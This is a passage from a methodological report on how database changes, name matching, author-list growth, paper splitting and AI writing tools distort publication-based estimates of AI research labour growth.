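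OpenAlex has used two kinds of subject code. The older codes, called concepts, came from matching a paper's title and other details to Wikipedia subjects. According to OpenAlex's *Topics*, the system assigned every concept that scored above a relevance threshold, along with any broader concepts above it. Recall was high but precision was low. Erdil and colleagues defined all four of their fields by concepts. For computer vision they required a paper to have two concepts, which removes some irrelevant papers but would still include a hospital study that ran a standard neural network on X-rays.

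The newer codes, called topics, have higher precision. Each paper gets up to three of 4,516 topics, and the most likely one determines its subfield. A paper that belongs to two fields, such as one on the statistics of cancer trials, is therefore counted in only one subfield and missed in the other. An analyst can recover some of these papers by searching all of each paper's topics.

Since October 2026, a language model has assigned the topics from each paper's title, abstract and journal or repository name. On arXiv papers, its choice of broad field agrees with the authors' own category 83 per cent of the time, up from 75 per cent for its predecessor. But OpenAlex divides all scholarship into only 26 such fields, so this agreement is weak evidence that the model can tell computer vision from the rest of computer science.

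A constant rate of false matches makes measured growth too low when the field grows faster than the other papers in the database, whereas a constant gap in coverage cancels out. Suppose a database holds 10,000 AI papers and 500,000 others, and a classifier finds all the AI papers but also mislabels 1 per cent of the others. The count is 15,000, of which a third are false matches. Over ten years, AI papers grow by 20 per cent a year and the others by 3 per cent. There are then about 61,900 AI papers and 6,700 false matches. The count has grown by 15.2 log points a year, while the field has grown by 18.2. An analyst can measure this error by reading a random sample of papers from the first years and another from the last.

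Defining the field by a list of conferences avoids having to classify papers and gives high precision, but it misses everything published elsewhere. The list also has to change as new conferences appear. ICLR, now one of the largest, did not exist at the start of many long time series, so with today's list, part of its rise would appear as growth of the field.

### When the database changes

A database can change its contents or rules partway through a series. If the analyst joins data from before and after the change, the effect of the change looks like growth or decline in research.

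OpenAlex inherited its concepts from Microsoft Academic Graph, a database that Microsoft has since closed. Series built on that database could continue only by switching to another source. At the end of 2023, OpenAlex (2023) warned users that topics would arrive in early 2024 and that some of the changes would break existing work. The concepts are still available, but OpenAlex no longer updates them. Erdil and colleagues' four series therefore can't safely continue under their original definitions, and switching to topics for the later years would change what each field contains.

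A bigger change came on 4 November 2025, when OpenAlex replaced its whole system with a rebuilt version called Walden (Priem, 2025, *Data Version 2 ("Walden") is now default for OpenAlex*). The new version added 190 million works, including datasets, software and the contents of thousands of repositories (OpenAlex, 2025). OpenAlex kept the old version available for only a few weeks, and later removed the tool for comparing the two because it no longer updated the old data.

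Haupka (2026), in *Walden*, compared copies of the database from September 2025 and February 2026, looking only at works published between 2018 and 2024. Those years were already over, so research activity could not have caused the differences.

| Type of source | September 2025 | February 2026 | Change | Jump in log points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journals | 37.2 million | 37.6 million | +1% | 1 |
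| Repositories | 7.1 million | 45.4 million | +540% | 186 |
| Conferences | 1.3 million | 0.8 million | −42% | −55 |

A series that took its first years from the old version and its last years from the new one would include the whole jump. Over ten years, that would add 18.6 log points a year to the measured growth in repository works and subtract 5.5 from the growth in conference works. Some of the missing conference papers may have moved to another type of source, but a count of conference papers would still miss them.

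Counts of journal articles depend much less on which copy is used. Haupka found that the number for 2018 hardly changed between the two copies, while the number for 2024 rose by 3.2 per cent. This raises growth between those years from 5.5 to 6.1 log points a year. Part of the increase may be 2024 articles that were indexed late, in the five months between the copies.

Corrections to the new system continued through 2026. OpenAlex's *Data update (repository source attribution fix)* (2026) covers 44 million works, many of which had been listed under the wrong repository or none. In February, Augustyn reported in *Topics missing from many works in latest snapshot* (2026) that about 27 per cent of works had no topic, including more than 32 million articles. Another user, Christos Petrou, replied that the gap began in October 2025 and peaked in November, when he thought more than 80 per cent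 of papers were affected. OpenAlex added topics to 35 million works on 3 March. An analyst who downloaded the data in February and selected papers by topic would have seen a false collapse in AI research at the end of 2025. Losing 80 per cent of one month's papers would remove about 7 per cent of the year's total.

OpenAlex also revised its document types, which separate articles from other kinds of work. On a sample of 1,000 works, OpenAlex found that the old types were right 69.3 per cent of the time and the new ones 78.1 per cent. The new topic model, introduced in October, changed the topics of old papers as well as new ones. OpenAlex published a frozen copy of the previous topic assignments, so analysts can still reproduce earlier results. These changes probably made the database more accurate, but they mean that two analysts can run the same query in different months and get different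 growth rates.

arXiv's data are more stable, but its admission rules have tightened. *Attention Authors* (2025), an arXiv notice dated 31 October 2025, requires computer science review articles and position papers to pass peer review at a journal or conference before arXiv will consider them. Some of these papers will now never appear, and others will appear months later than they would have before. An analyst whose series crosses that date could remove review and position papers from all years, although doing so requires a classifier, since arXiv has no category for them.

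In January 2026 arXiv also changed its endorsement rule, which determines who may submit without another researcher vouching for them. Li and colleagues report that automatic endorsement now requires both an institutional email address and an earlier arXiv paper in the relevant area. Newcomers without such a paper need a personal endorsement. In July, CERN Courier (2026) reported that authors who submit unchecked output from a language model risk a year's suspension. The endorsement rule may reduce the number of first-time authors more than the number of papers, so it could change output per author even if researchers work as before. Its effect will be hard to isolate because AI tools were increasing submissions at the same time.

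### Matching names to people

When matching names to people, the author count will be too low if two people named Wei Zhang are treated as one author, and too high if one person who publishes as both "J. Smith" and "Jane Smith" is treated as two.

Common names are the hardest to match because a name alone can't show whether two papers are by the same person. Different Chinese names, for example, often become identical when written in Latin letters. Analysts then have to rely on other evidence, such as coauthors, employers, earlier papers or an ORCID identifier, a number that researchers can register to distinguish themselves from others with the same name. There is little such evidence for a student with a single paper and no ORCID.

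Li and colleagues first removed differences in accents, capitals and punctuation from authors' names. They then merged two versions of a name only if at least two papers linked by DBLP records or digital identifiers supported the match. The two steps lowered the 2025 count of computer science authors by 1.4 per cent compared with counting the raw names. Most of the reduction came from the first step, since merging changed no year's count by more than 0.3 per cent.

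Even if the whole 1.4 per cent had built up since 2010–2012, it would have added only about 0.1 log points a year. But the 1.4 per cent is how much cleaning changed the total, and the remaining error could be larger. Wrongly merging some people and wrongly splitting others partly cancel out in a total, and a cautious rule for merging spellings does not separate people who share exactly the same name.

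Those shared names become a bigger problem as a field grows. For example, a field might have 20,000 authors, a fifth of whom have one of 4,000 equally common names, while everyone else has a unique name. On average, about 2,530 of the common names are in use, so the 4,000 people who have them are counted as 2,530. When the field reaches 200,000 authors, 40,000 people share the 4,000 common names and are counted as 4,000. The total number of distinct names rises from about 18,500 to 164,000. If this takes ten years, the count grows by 21.8 log points a year, while the real number of authors grows by 23.0. The error is noticeable but far smaller than the differences between records.

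Databases that assign author identifiers can mistakenly give one person several. Li and colleagues linked authors who joined arXiv's computer science categories to their OpenAlex profiles and found that about 15 per cent had more than one. A count of OpenAlex profiles will therefore include some researchers twice, at least in years when both profiles have papers.

The rebuild of OpenAlex introduced more errors. Altena (2025) found that obsolete identifiers had returned, in *Walden author IDs in works no longer match author IDs in authors*, and decided not to use the new data until OpenAlex removed those identifiers. Summers (2025), in *Walden authorships*, found a paper whose author list had shrunk from 601 names to 100. Few machine learning papers have so many authors, but those that do describe some of the largest projects. Shortening their author lists would remove people from the author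 count and raise the fractional credit of everyone left.

### Checklist for choosing a record

- Download the whole series on one day and keep the files, along with the version of the database and of any classifier.
- Start from an average of several years, and check that every conference in the sample met in each of them.
- Leave out recent years until a later download shows that their totals have stopped rising.
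- Read about a hundred papers from each end of the series and note how many fall outside the field.
- List the most prolific "authors" in the latest year. Several hundred papers under one name usually means several people.
- Calculate growth in one preprint record and one formal record over the same years, and report r for both.

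## From publishing authors to labour: turnover, longer author lists and split papers

After choosing a record and matching the names, an analyst has yearly counts of papers and distinct authors, and the list of names on each paper. In arXiv's AI categories, papers and authors have grown at almost the same rate since 2010, while author lists have nearly doubled in length. About two-thirds of the people who published in arXiv's computer science categories in 2025 had first appeared there after 2021, and many of them were on only one paper each. The similar growth in papers and authors suggests a workforce growing at the same rate, with each member publishing about as much as before, but how fast labour grew depends on how much working time the added names represent.

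### Papers and authors grew together

Li and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence. They counted 542,584 papers and 569,869 authors in arXiv's AI categories between 2010 and 2025, using a copy of the metadata dated July 2026. They calculated how much of the growth in papers came from more people publishing and how much from people publishing more. They did the same for formal publications in DBLP and for submissions to ICLR.

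Let P be the number of papers in a year, A the number of distinct authors, and H the number of names on all the author lists together. A person with three papers adds three to H and one to A. Mean team size is H/P. Whole-count output, the number of papers the average author appears on, is H/A. Fractional credits add up to P, so the average author gets P/A. Dividing whole-count output by team size gives the same result:

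fractional output per author = (H/A) / (H/P) = P/A

In arXiv computer science, the average author appeared on 1.54 papers a year in 2010–2012 and 2.36 in 2023–2025. Team size rose from 2.64 to 4.75 authors per paper. Authors appeared on about 50% more papers but shared each one with more people, so fractional output per author fell from 0.58 to 0.50 papers a year.

Fractional output is therefore the number of papers divided by the number of people, regardless of how coauthors shared the work. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) reports that ICML, another large machine learning conference, received 24,661 submissions from 76,159 authors in 2026. That is 0.32 papers per author.

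Since P = A × (P/A), paper growth in log points is author growth plus growth in papers per author. In the AI categories, author growth accounts for 102.7 per cent of paper growth under fractional counting, which is above 100 per cent because output per author fell slightly. Under first-author counting, the share is 97.4 per cent.

The table converts these shares into growth rates. It also includes an older study, *Author Growth Outstrips Publication Growth in Computer Science* (Blackburn, McKinley and Xie, 2019), which counted papers from conferences and workshops sponsored by the ACM, a professional society for computing.

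| Record and period | Papers (log points a year) | Authors | First authors | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv, AI categories, 2010–2012 to 2023–2025 | 28.8 | 29.5 | 28.0 | Li and colleagues |
| arXiv, computer science, 2010–2012 to 2021–2023 | 19.4 | 20.9 | 19.2 | Li and colleagues |
| ICLR submissions, 2017 to 2025 | 39.7 | 40.2 | – | Li and colleagues |
| DBLP, computer science, 2010–2012 to 2021–2023 | 5.0 | 6.7 | 5.2 | Li and colleagues |
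| ACM proceedings, 1990 to 2012 | 8.9 | 10.1 | – | Blackburn and colleagues |

On arXiv, it makes little difference whether one counts papers, authors or first authors. For the AI categories, an r of 1.0 from the paper count becomes 0.97 from the author count and 1.03 from the first-author count. The choice matters more in DBLP, where the number of papers grew slowly while author lists kept getting longer. There, an r of 1.0 from the paper count becomes 0.75 from the author count.

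Between 2022 and 2025, the rise in the number of authors accounted for 98.9 per cent of the growth in arXiv computer science papers under fractional counting. Under first-author counting, the rise in the number of first authors accounted for 91.1 per cent, though first authors were also starting to lead more papers each.

Chen and colleagues found that papers per staff member doubled, to more than 4.5 a year. Papers per author could still have stayed flat if each professor worked with twice as many students, because they count only academic staff and leave out students and company researchers. They also split the count for anyone who works in several areas between those areas. Using the staff count to measure labour would give about half the growth rate that the papers give, and so about twice the r. Students do much of the research, so the staff count probably grew more slowly than labour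 did.

### The same work, published in different ways

The identity is true whatever researchers do, so it can't distinguish a larger workforce from a change in publishing habits. Suppose ten people work full-time for a year on five studies, two people to a study. One of the two leads the study, and the other writes code and runs experiments. They could publish the same ten FTE of work in at least six ways:

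| How they publish | Papers | Authors | First authors | Team size | Whole-count output | Fractional output | First-author output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One paper per study, leader's name only | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One paper per study, both names | 5 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| One paper per study, all ten names on every paper | 5 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Two papers per study, leader's name only | 10 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
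| Two papers per study, both names, leader always first | 10 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Two papers per study, both names, each first once | 10 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

If the leaders split every study into two papers and sign them alone, fractional output doubles. If they also start naming their partners, it falls back to 1, which hides the split. The two changes cancel only because the partners had not appeared on any paper before. Putting all ten names on every paper makes the author lists five times as long as naming just the leader and partner, but it adds no new people, so the author count and fractional output stay the same.

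First-author output shows the split if the leader is first on both papers. If the partners take turns, it also stays at 1. A group that moves from one paper under the leader's name to two papers with both names, each partner first on one, has doubled its papers, authors and first authors without doing any more work. The decomposition would attribute all of that growth to authors. Those three counts would be the same if the group had instead hired ten more people and kept publishing as before, but team size and whole-count output would have stayed at 1 instead of rising to 2.

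Papers per author and authors per paper have both risen in machine learning. But they also rise when people take part in more joint projects, so an analyst needs separate evidence on splitting and on author lists.

### Looking for split papers

Salami-slicing means dividing one study into several papers. It could show up as shared text across an author's papers, shorter papers, or more papers per first author.

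Paper length is a weak sign of splitting in machine learning because conferences limit it. A group that splits a study in two can fill both papers to the limit with extra experiments or background.

First-author output gives a rough upper limit on how much more often lead researchers now split a study into several papers and take first place on each. In the AI categories, papers per first author rose by only about 10 per cent in 13 years. If leaders had commonly started to publish each study as two papers, the figure would have risen far more, unless they also led fewer studies or gave first place on some papers to colleagues. An average can hide changes among individuals, however. Li and colleagues studied people who were in the top 5 per cent by first-author output in 2018–2020 and who published as first authors in both 2021 and 2025. Their median output stayed at two papers a year, but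 the mean rose by about a third because a minority published more.

Fanelli and Larivière (2016), in *Researchers' Individual Publication Rate Has Not Increased in a Century*, used the same two measures to look for slicing across science. They followed 41,427 researchers in Web of Science who began publishing between 1900 and 1998, and counted each person's papers over their first 15 years of publishing. To avoid mixing up people who share a name, they used only names with at least three initials. Researchers published more papers in recent decades, but they also had more coauthors. Fractional output declined over the century as a whole, and first-author output did not rise. They conclude that fears of a literature flooded with sliced papers are probably wrong or exaggerated.

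Their result is good evidence against slicing by researchers who publish alone or with a fixed group. It is weaker evidence when coauthors change, because the sample excludes anyone who stopped publishing within 15 years. Suppose a professor splits one study into two papers and adds a student, who later leaves research, to both. The professor has two half-credits instead of one full credit, so the professor's fractional output is unchanged. If the student is first author on one of the papers, the professor's first-author output is unchanged too. Fanelli and Larivière also acknowledge that people whose roles once went uncredited may now become authors. The newest researchers in their sample started in 1998, long before the growth in machine learning.

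Comparing texts is more direct. In *Patterns of Text Reuse in a Scientific Corpus*, Citron and Ginsparg (2014) searched about 757,000 arXiv articles from 1991 to mid-2012 for shared sequences of seven words. Roughly 100,000 pairs of articles with a common author shared at least 100 sequences, equivalent to about 35 sentences. Most of this reuse was in reviews, theses and similar papers, where researchers generally accept it. Among other articles, fewer than 0.6 per cent shared at least half of their sequences with another article. Citron and Ginsparg also say that heavy self-copying is not the norm in computer science, where conferences are a main venue for original work.

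They also describe two people who each posted about 175 articles between 2000 and mid-2012. Only one of them habitually reused text, so high output is poor evidence of slicing.

The closest thing to a measurement of paper splitting in machine learning comes from the organisers of AAAI-26, a general AI conference. In *AAAI-26 Dual Submissions*, Wagstaff, Biswas and colleagues (2026) looked for authors who had submitted the same work more than once. They distinguish between exact copies, reworded copies, competing solutions to one problem that don't mention each other, and salami slices, which present closely related parts of one system. They had OpenAI's GPT-5 compare the full text of 16,770 pairs of submissions that shared at least one author and score the overlap from 0 to 5. It gave 298 pairs a 4 or a 5. These pairs involved 545 of the 22,423 manuscripts under review, or 2.4 per cent.

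If each of the 298 pairs was really one study, splitting and duplication added at most 298 papers, or 1.3 per cent of the total. If the practice had started from nothing in 2010–2012 and been equally common on arXiv, it would have added about 0.1 log points a year to paper growth.

Wagstaff and colleagues think the true number of violations is much higher, and they found some that GPT-5 had scored as low as 2. They were also looking for rule-breaking and asked the model whether the authors were trying to game the system, so a careful division of one project into two papers with different text and results would probably get a low score. They compared papers under review at the same time, so they could not find a study split between one year and the next.

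Their data also allow a much more pessimistic estimate. A statistical model divided the shared-author pairs into two groups by the similarity of their titles and abstracts, and put 38 per cent, or about 6,500 pairs, in the more similar group. If every one of those pairs were a single study split in two, up to 29 per cent of the submissions would be surplus. If splitting had risen from nothing to that level over 13 years, it would have added 2.6 log points a year, less than a tenth of the growth in arXiv's AI papers. This assumption is extreme, since research groups tend to work on one topic for years and most of the pairs are probably separate studies.

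Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *More of the same?*, studied a different kind of repetition. They compared papers in eight fields with fixed-size samples of earlier work and excluded pairs with a shared author, so they measured how much research groups resemble each other. The share of text that closely resembled recent papers was stable until 2020 and then tripled, from 0.43 to 1.34 per cent in 2025. In machine learning, with generic passages filtered out, it rose by a factor of about 2.8. Running the same comparison each year only on pairs with a shared author would be a much better test for slicing.

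Conference organisers already treat paper splitting as a problem. *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, describes a growing concern about authors who submit many papers with small variations on one theme. ICML now counts an author's other submissions as earlier work, and authors must cite and discuss the related ones. The paper gives no figure for how common the practice is.

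Researchers may also disagree on what counts as slicing. In *Insights into the effects of indicators on knowledge production in Astronomy* (2018), one astronomer said that it rarely happens and another that it happens all the time. Some astronomers split results because shorter papers communicate them better. The motive matters for research ethics, but splitting distorts a labour series in the same way whatever the motive.

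### Why author lists have grown

Author lists may have grown longer because each paper takes more work. Economists argue that as a field advances, each person can master a smaller part of it, so a new result needs people with more kinds of expertise. They call this the burden of knowledge. AI papers have gained references as well as authors, which fits this explanation. But reference lists could also be longer because researchers now cite more strictly, and researchers might collaborate more because supervisors and employers expect more papers from them.

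If that second explanation is right, each name on a paper represents less work. Fanelli and Larivière suggest that researchers have responded to pressure to publish mainly by collaborating more widely, which puts their names on more papers for the same effort. They accept that most of the growth in coauthorship comes from the needs of research, but think coauthorship rose too quickly in biomedicine for the complexity of the research to be the only cause.

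The two accounts imply different trends in whole-count output. If each paper needs more labour and people work as much as before, team size rises but the average person appears on no more papers. If people instead add each other's names to papers, team size and whole-count output rise together. Biologists trained at EMBL, a European molecular biology laboratory, show the first pattern. *The changing career paths of PhDs and postdocs trained at EMBL* reports that the number of authors per article more than doubled between 1995 and 2020, while the number of articles per researcher did not change.

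The table compares the changes that Li and colleagues report for several fields. Its last column is the number of distinct people divided by the number of papers, which is the inverse of fractional output.

| Record | Team size | Papers the average author appears on | Distinct authors per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv, AI categories, 2010–2012 to 2023–2025 | +87% | +70% | +10% |
| ICLR submissions, 2017 to 2025 | +44% | +37% | +5% |
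| arXiv, physics, 2010–2012 to 2023–2025 | +55% | +18% | +32% |
| arXiv, mathematics, 2010–2012 to 2023–2025 | +25% | +4% | +21% |
| DBLP, computer science, 2010 to 2023 | +35% | +10% | +23% |

Author lists in AI have grown longer mostly because people appear on more papers than their predecessors did. The number of distinct people per paper is only about 10 per cent higher than it was 13 years earlier. Unless the average author now spends more of the year on research, labour per paper has risen by about the same amount, far less than the 87 per cent that team size would suggest. Some of the rise in whole-count output on arXiv could come from authors posting a larger share of their work there, but the same pattern appears at ICLR, where that problem doesn't arise.

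This doesn't prove that the added coauthors did little. Someone who spends two months on each of six projects does as much research as someone who spends a year on one. An analyst would need to know what each person on the list did to tell whether the added coauthors did little or split their time across several projects.

Yang, Pei and Wu (2025), in *Writing Patterns Reveal a Hidden Division of Labor in Scientific Teams*, inferred who wrote which parts of 730,914 papers from 1991 to 2023. They used the papers' source files in LaTeX, the typesetting language in which most arXiv authors write. LaTeX users often define their own shorthand commands, so when a command from someone's earlier papers appeared in a joint paper, Yang and colleagues credited that person with part of the writing. In computer science, writing contributions fell steeply from the first author down the list, while in economics,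 where authors often appear in alphabetical order, they varied little with position. First authors concentrated on methods and results, and last authors on introductions and discussions.

The steep decline suggests that giving every coauthor the same credit, as fractional counting does, is wrong. The specialisation, however, fits the view that papers draw on different skills. Shorthand commands only show who wrote the text, so a coauthor who spent months running experiments may go undetected. The method may also miss newcomers, who have few earlier papers for comparison. When Yang and colleagues checked the method against authors' own statements about who did what, 88 per cent of the contributions it found were correct, but it missed 31 per cent of those the authors had declared.

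Very prolific authors are the clearest case of small contributions per paper. *Publication Trends in Artificial Intelligence Conferences* (Azad and Banu, 2024) covers 87,137 papers from 11 conferences between 2014 and 2023. One person was an author of more than 80 of the papers published in 2023, which leaves about two and a half days per paper in a year of about 200 working days. At CVPR, a computer vision conference, about 1 per cent of the authors in 2023 had five or more papers, and their names were on more than half of the papers.

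Appearing on half of the papers does not mean doing half of the work. Whole counting would give someone with 80 papers as much weight as 80 people with one paper each, but one person can supply at most one FTE. An author count counts each person once, so prolific authors barely affect it. Fractional counting falls in between. According to Li and colleagues, 2,512 people had more than four fractional papers in arXiv computer science in 2025, which works out at 0.8 per cent of authors and about 11 per cent of papers. In the ACM's proceedings in 2012, the most prolific 1 per cent of authors accounted for only 3 per cent of papers.

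Organisers have begun to limit such authors, which will affect later counts. *Submission policies for ICLR 2027* sets a maximum of 20 submissions per author and says that even 20 is hard to reconcile with a meaningful contribution to each. Fewer than 0.2 per cent of authors exceeded that number the year before, so the cap should remove few people from an author count. Another new rule, which allows authors to submit only one paper with no qualified reviewer among its authors, could matter more. ICLR recognises that newcomers may now offer authorship to an experienced researcher who did none of the work. That would raise team size, but it would add to the author count only if the experienced researcher was not already on another submission.

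Longer author lists affect the growth rate less than their length suggests. Adding minor contributors to a paper does not change who is first, so a count of first authors excludes them. In the AI categories, the number of first authors grew by 28.0 log points a year and the number of all authors by 29.5. Even if every added coauthor did nothing, switching to first authors would lower the growth rate by only 1.5 points. The first-author count could still overstate labour if groups divide the same work among more lead authors, as in the ten-person example.

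### From heads to working time

An author count gives full-time and occasional researchers equal weight, which distorts its growth rate only if the mix of the two changes. Li and colleagues' figures for arXiv computer science show how much the mix can change in four years. The shares of papers in the table come from multiplying the number of people in each group by their average output.

| Group | People | Fractional output, 2021 | Fractional output, 2025 | Share of 2025 authors | Share of 2025 papers |
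|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First appeared after 2021 | 203,928 | – | 0.328 | 66% | 44% |
| Returned after an absence in 2021 | 36,574 | – | 0.493 | 12% | 12% |
| Published in both years | 68,081 | 0.699 | 0.988 | 22% | 44% |
| Published in 2021 but not in 2025 | 87,539 | 0.342 | – | – | – |

The number of authors rose from 155,620 to 308,583, or 17.1 log points a year. More than half of those who published on arXiv in 2021 did not do so in 2025. They may still have been doing research but publishing elsewhere, waiting for a paper to be reviewed, or working at a company that keeps its results private.

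People also move in and out of the count because they don't publish every year. Li and colleagues followed people who first published in computer science between 2010 and 2022. Those who started with an established coauthor published in 45 per cent of the following three years on average, and those who started in teams made up entirely of newcomers published in 30 per cent. A yearly count therefore misses many people who are still working, and it misses fewer if researchers start publishing more often. If the share of a fixed workforce that publishes in a given year rises from 60 to 80 per cent over 13 years, the author count grows by 2.2 log points a year with no change in labour. Since the average author now appears on more papers, part of the measured growth probably comes from more frequent publishing. Counting everyone who published within a three-year window would reduce this effect.

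Some new names also belong to existing researchers. About three-quarters of the people who first appeared in arXiv computer science between 2010 and 2024 had already published elsewhere. The number of newcomers each year who had already published in computer science rose 6.9-fold over that period, or 13.8 log points a year. The number who had published only in other subjects rose 19.9-fold, and the number with no earlier record rose 20.9-fold, both between 21 and 22 log points a year.

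Established computer scientists who begin to post on arXiv add no labour to the field, but someone who moves from physics to machine learning does. Many others probably contribute only a little of their time. Of the 26,104 people who arrived from other subjects in 2024, about 40 per cent came from the life sciences and medicine, and 35 per cent from engineering. A doctor who supplies the scans for one paper on medical images is counted as one author but contributes perhaps a few hundredths of an FTE.

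The definition of the field affects how many such people the count includes. Li and colleagues' AI sample has about 1.05 distinct authors per paper over 16 years. Shirouyeh, Schiffauerova and Ebadi (2024), in *Predicting Star Scientists in the Field of Artificial Intelligence*, searched Scopus for "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" and "deep learning" and found 162,561 authors on 46,341 publications from 2000 to 2019, or 3.5 per paper. A search like that includes many applied papers whose authors seldom appear again.

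The share of occasional authors on arXiv has risen, which makes headcount grow faster than labour. Li and colleagues define low output as less than a quarter of a paper under fractional counting. In 2025, nine-tenths of the people below this threshold had a single paper with at least five authors. People below the threshold made up 57 per cent of authors in their first year on arXiv, 39 per cent of those who had arrived one to three years earlier, and 27 per cent of everyone else. Weighting these shares by group size puts about 43 per cent of all authors in 2025 below the threshold, up from about 35 per cent in 2021.

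The number of low-output authors therefore rose from about 55,000 to 132,000, and the number of other authors from about 101,000 to 177,000. If a low-output author contributes 0.1 FTE and every other author 0.5, labour grew by 14.9 log points a year, while the author count grew by 17.1. If low-output authors contributed nothing, labour grew by 14.0 log points a year, and an r of 1.0 based on all authors would become 1.2.

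That correction is probably too large. A single paper is enough to reach the threshold if it has four authors but not if it has five, so longer author lists push people below it even if they do as much work as before. Blackburn and colleagues also found no sign of the problem in an earlier period, 1990 to 2012. The number of authors whose publications spanned at least five years grew by 10.6 per cent a year, the same rate as for all authors, so dropping occasional authors would not have changed the growth rate. An analyst can run the same check on any series by counting only people who have published in several different years.

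Author counts have the opposite problem with people who published in both 2021 and 2025. They give these people the same weight in both years, although their fractional output rose by 41.3 per cent. Some of them probably did more research in 2025. For example, a first-year student in 2021 might have been a full-time researcher by then. Others may have gained coauthorships as they began to lead groups, or needed less time for each paper, partly because of AI assistance. The same figure for people who published in both 2017 and 2021 would show how much of the rise is ordinary career progress.

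The answer matters because these people account for 44 per cent of the papers. If fractional output measures labour perfectly, labour in arXiv computer science grew by 16.9 log points a year, as fast as papers did. If this group did no more work in 2025 than in 2021, and fractional output is a fair measure for everyone else, labour grew by 13.4 log points a year.

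## Papers written with or by AI systems

AI tools can save researchers time on each paper, which raises k in the identity P = L × s × k, so the number of papers grows faster than the labour behind them. Until late 2025, AI systems mainly helped people write, which probably added no more than a few log points a year to the growth of paper counts. The 2026 counts are harder to use because researchers now have AI agents that can plan a study, run the experiments and draft the text with little supervision, and submissions to ICLR tripled in a year.

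### Writing help from 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT, the first widely used chatbot based on a large language model, in November 2022. Liang, Manning and Zou (2025) used shifts in word frequency across 1.1 million papers to estimate how much text language models had modified. Their estimates reached 22 per cent in computer science papers by September 2024, and 9 per cent in mathematics papers.

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, estimated how much this help raised researchers' output. They collected 2.1 million preprints from arXiv, the biology server bioRxiv and SSRN, which covers the social sciences and law, dated January 2018 to June 2024. They left out the core AI subfields to avoid mistaking the boom in AI research for an effect of the tools. To detect AI writing, they had a language model rewrite abstracts from before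 2023, compared the vocabulary of the two versions, and looked for the rewrites' pattern in later abstracts. They treated authors as adopters from the month of their first paper to pass a threshold for AI writing, and compared adopters' output before and after that month with that of similar authors who had not adopted.

Adopters' output rose by 36.2 per cent on arXiv, 52.9 per cent on bioRxiv and 59.8 per cent on SSRN. Researchers with Asian names gained most, up to 89.3 per cent, while those with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries gained as little as 23.7 per cent. This fits the idea that the models mainly saved time on writing in a second language. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 230 publications and records, also cites gains of 15 per cent in 2023 and 36 per cent in 2024.

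Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, object that dating adoption by an author's first flagged paper produces a gain even if the tools do nothing. If a detector flags each paper with probability p, it flags at least one of n papers with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. At p = 0.2, that is 20 per cent for a month with one paper and 49 per cent for a month with three, so an author's "adoption" tends to fall in a busy month. The months before it cannot contain a flagged paper, so their average output is lower than usual. If an author's monthly output follows a Poisson distribution with mean μ, expected output is μ(1 − p) in the month before the first flag and returns to μ afterwards. Comparing the two gives a gain of −ln(1 − p), or 22 log points at p = 0.2.

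Renault and colleagues then rebuilt the arXiv analysis and found an average gain of 36 log points after adoption. They repeated it with flags that had nothing to do with AI:

- When they flagged abstracts containing the words "data", "paper" or "find", the gain was 37 log points.
- When they flagged papers at random, it was 30.
- When they applied the original detector to 2020–2022, before ChatGPT existed, it was 11. The detector flagged fewer papers in those years, which makes the bias smaller.

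They conclude that this design can't show an effect of language models on output, not that there is none. Kusumegi and colleagues had warned that they did not establish causation and that the adoption date might depend on productivity. Dividing recent paper counts by 1.36 is therefore not a sound way to correct them.

The estimate is still useful as a rough upper limit. If 22 per cent of computer scientists had each written 36 per cent more papers, total papers would have risen by 8 per cent, or about 4 log points a year between ChatGPT's release and September 2024. Computer science papers on arXiv grew by about 17 log points a year between 2021 and 2025, far more than writing help could explain. The effect is not visible in other fields. Contaldi (2026) searched arXiv's monthly totals for changes in the growth rate and found that papers outside computer science grew by 8.1 per cent a year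 from January 2022 to November 2025, about as fast as the whole archive had grown before.

### AI in place of coauthors

Language models can also do work that researchers used to share with coauthors, such as coding and statistical analysis. In *Return of the solo author*, Matsui (2026) looked for signs of this in more than 300 million works in OpenAlex. The share of papers with a single author had been falling for decades, but after ChatGPT's release the decline stopped or partly reversed in most fields. In computer science, the yearly change in the share was about 1.7 percentage points higher after the release than before. In chemistry and physics, where much of the work needs laboratories and instruments, the trend barely changed.

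The timing does not match ChatGPT's release perfectly. Researchers had written most of the peer-reviewed papers published in early 2023 before ChatGPT came out, and the decline in solo papers had already begun to slow. Among the journals and conferences that OpenAlex covered throughout 2018–2024, the decline slowed sharply but did not reverse. But Matsui also found the change among people who had previously published only with others. Their solo papers stayed close to the subjects of their joint work, covered a narrower range and leaned towards computation, as one would expect if a model had taken over the coauthors' tasks.

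Suppose two researchers used to write one paper a year together and now write one each with a model's help. The numbers of papers and first authors double, while the total number of authors and the amount of human labour stay the same. Counting all authors therefore measures labour correctly in this case, while counting papers or first authors overstates it by the same amount. Counting first authors has this problem even though it works well when author lists are padded.

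### The jump of 2026

*Explaining the New Policies*, from STOC, a leading theoretical computer science conference, gives rounded ICLR submission counts of 12,000 for 2025, 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027. In its retrospective, ICLR (2026) reports 19,525 valid submissions for 2026. The organisers rejected 779 of them without a decision on their merits, authors withdrew 5,042, and 5,355 were accepted. According to a table Hiemstra (2026) shared on social media, ICLR 2027 received more submissions than all earlier ICLR conferences combined.

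A threefold rise in one year is 110 log points, and an analyst who held s and k constant would conclude that research labour had also tripled. ICML had about 0.32 papers per author in 2026. At that ratio, 20,000 submissions would have about 62,000 authors and 60,000 would have about 185,000, so ICLR would have had to attract about 123,000 more people within a year. By comparison, all of computer science on arXiv gained about 153,000 authors in the four years to 2025.

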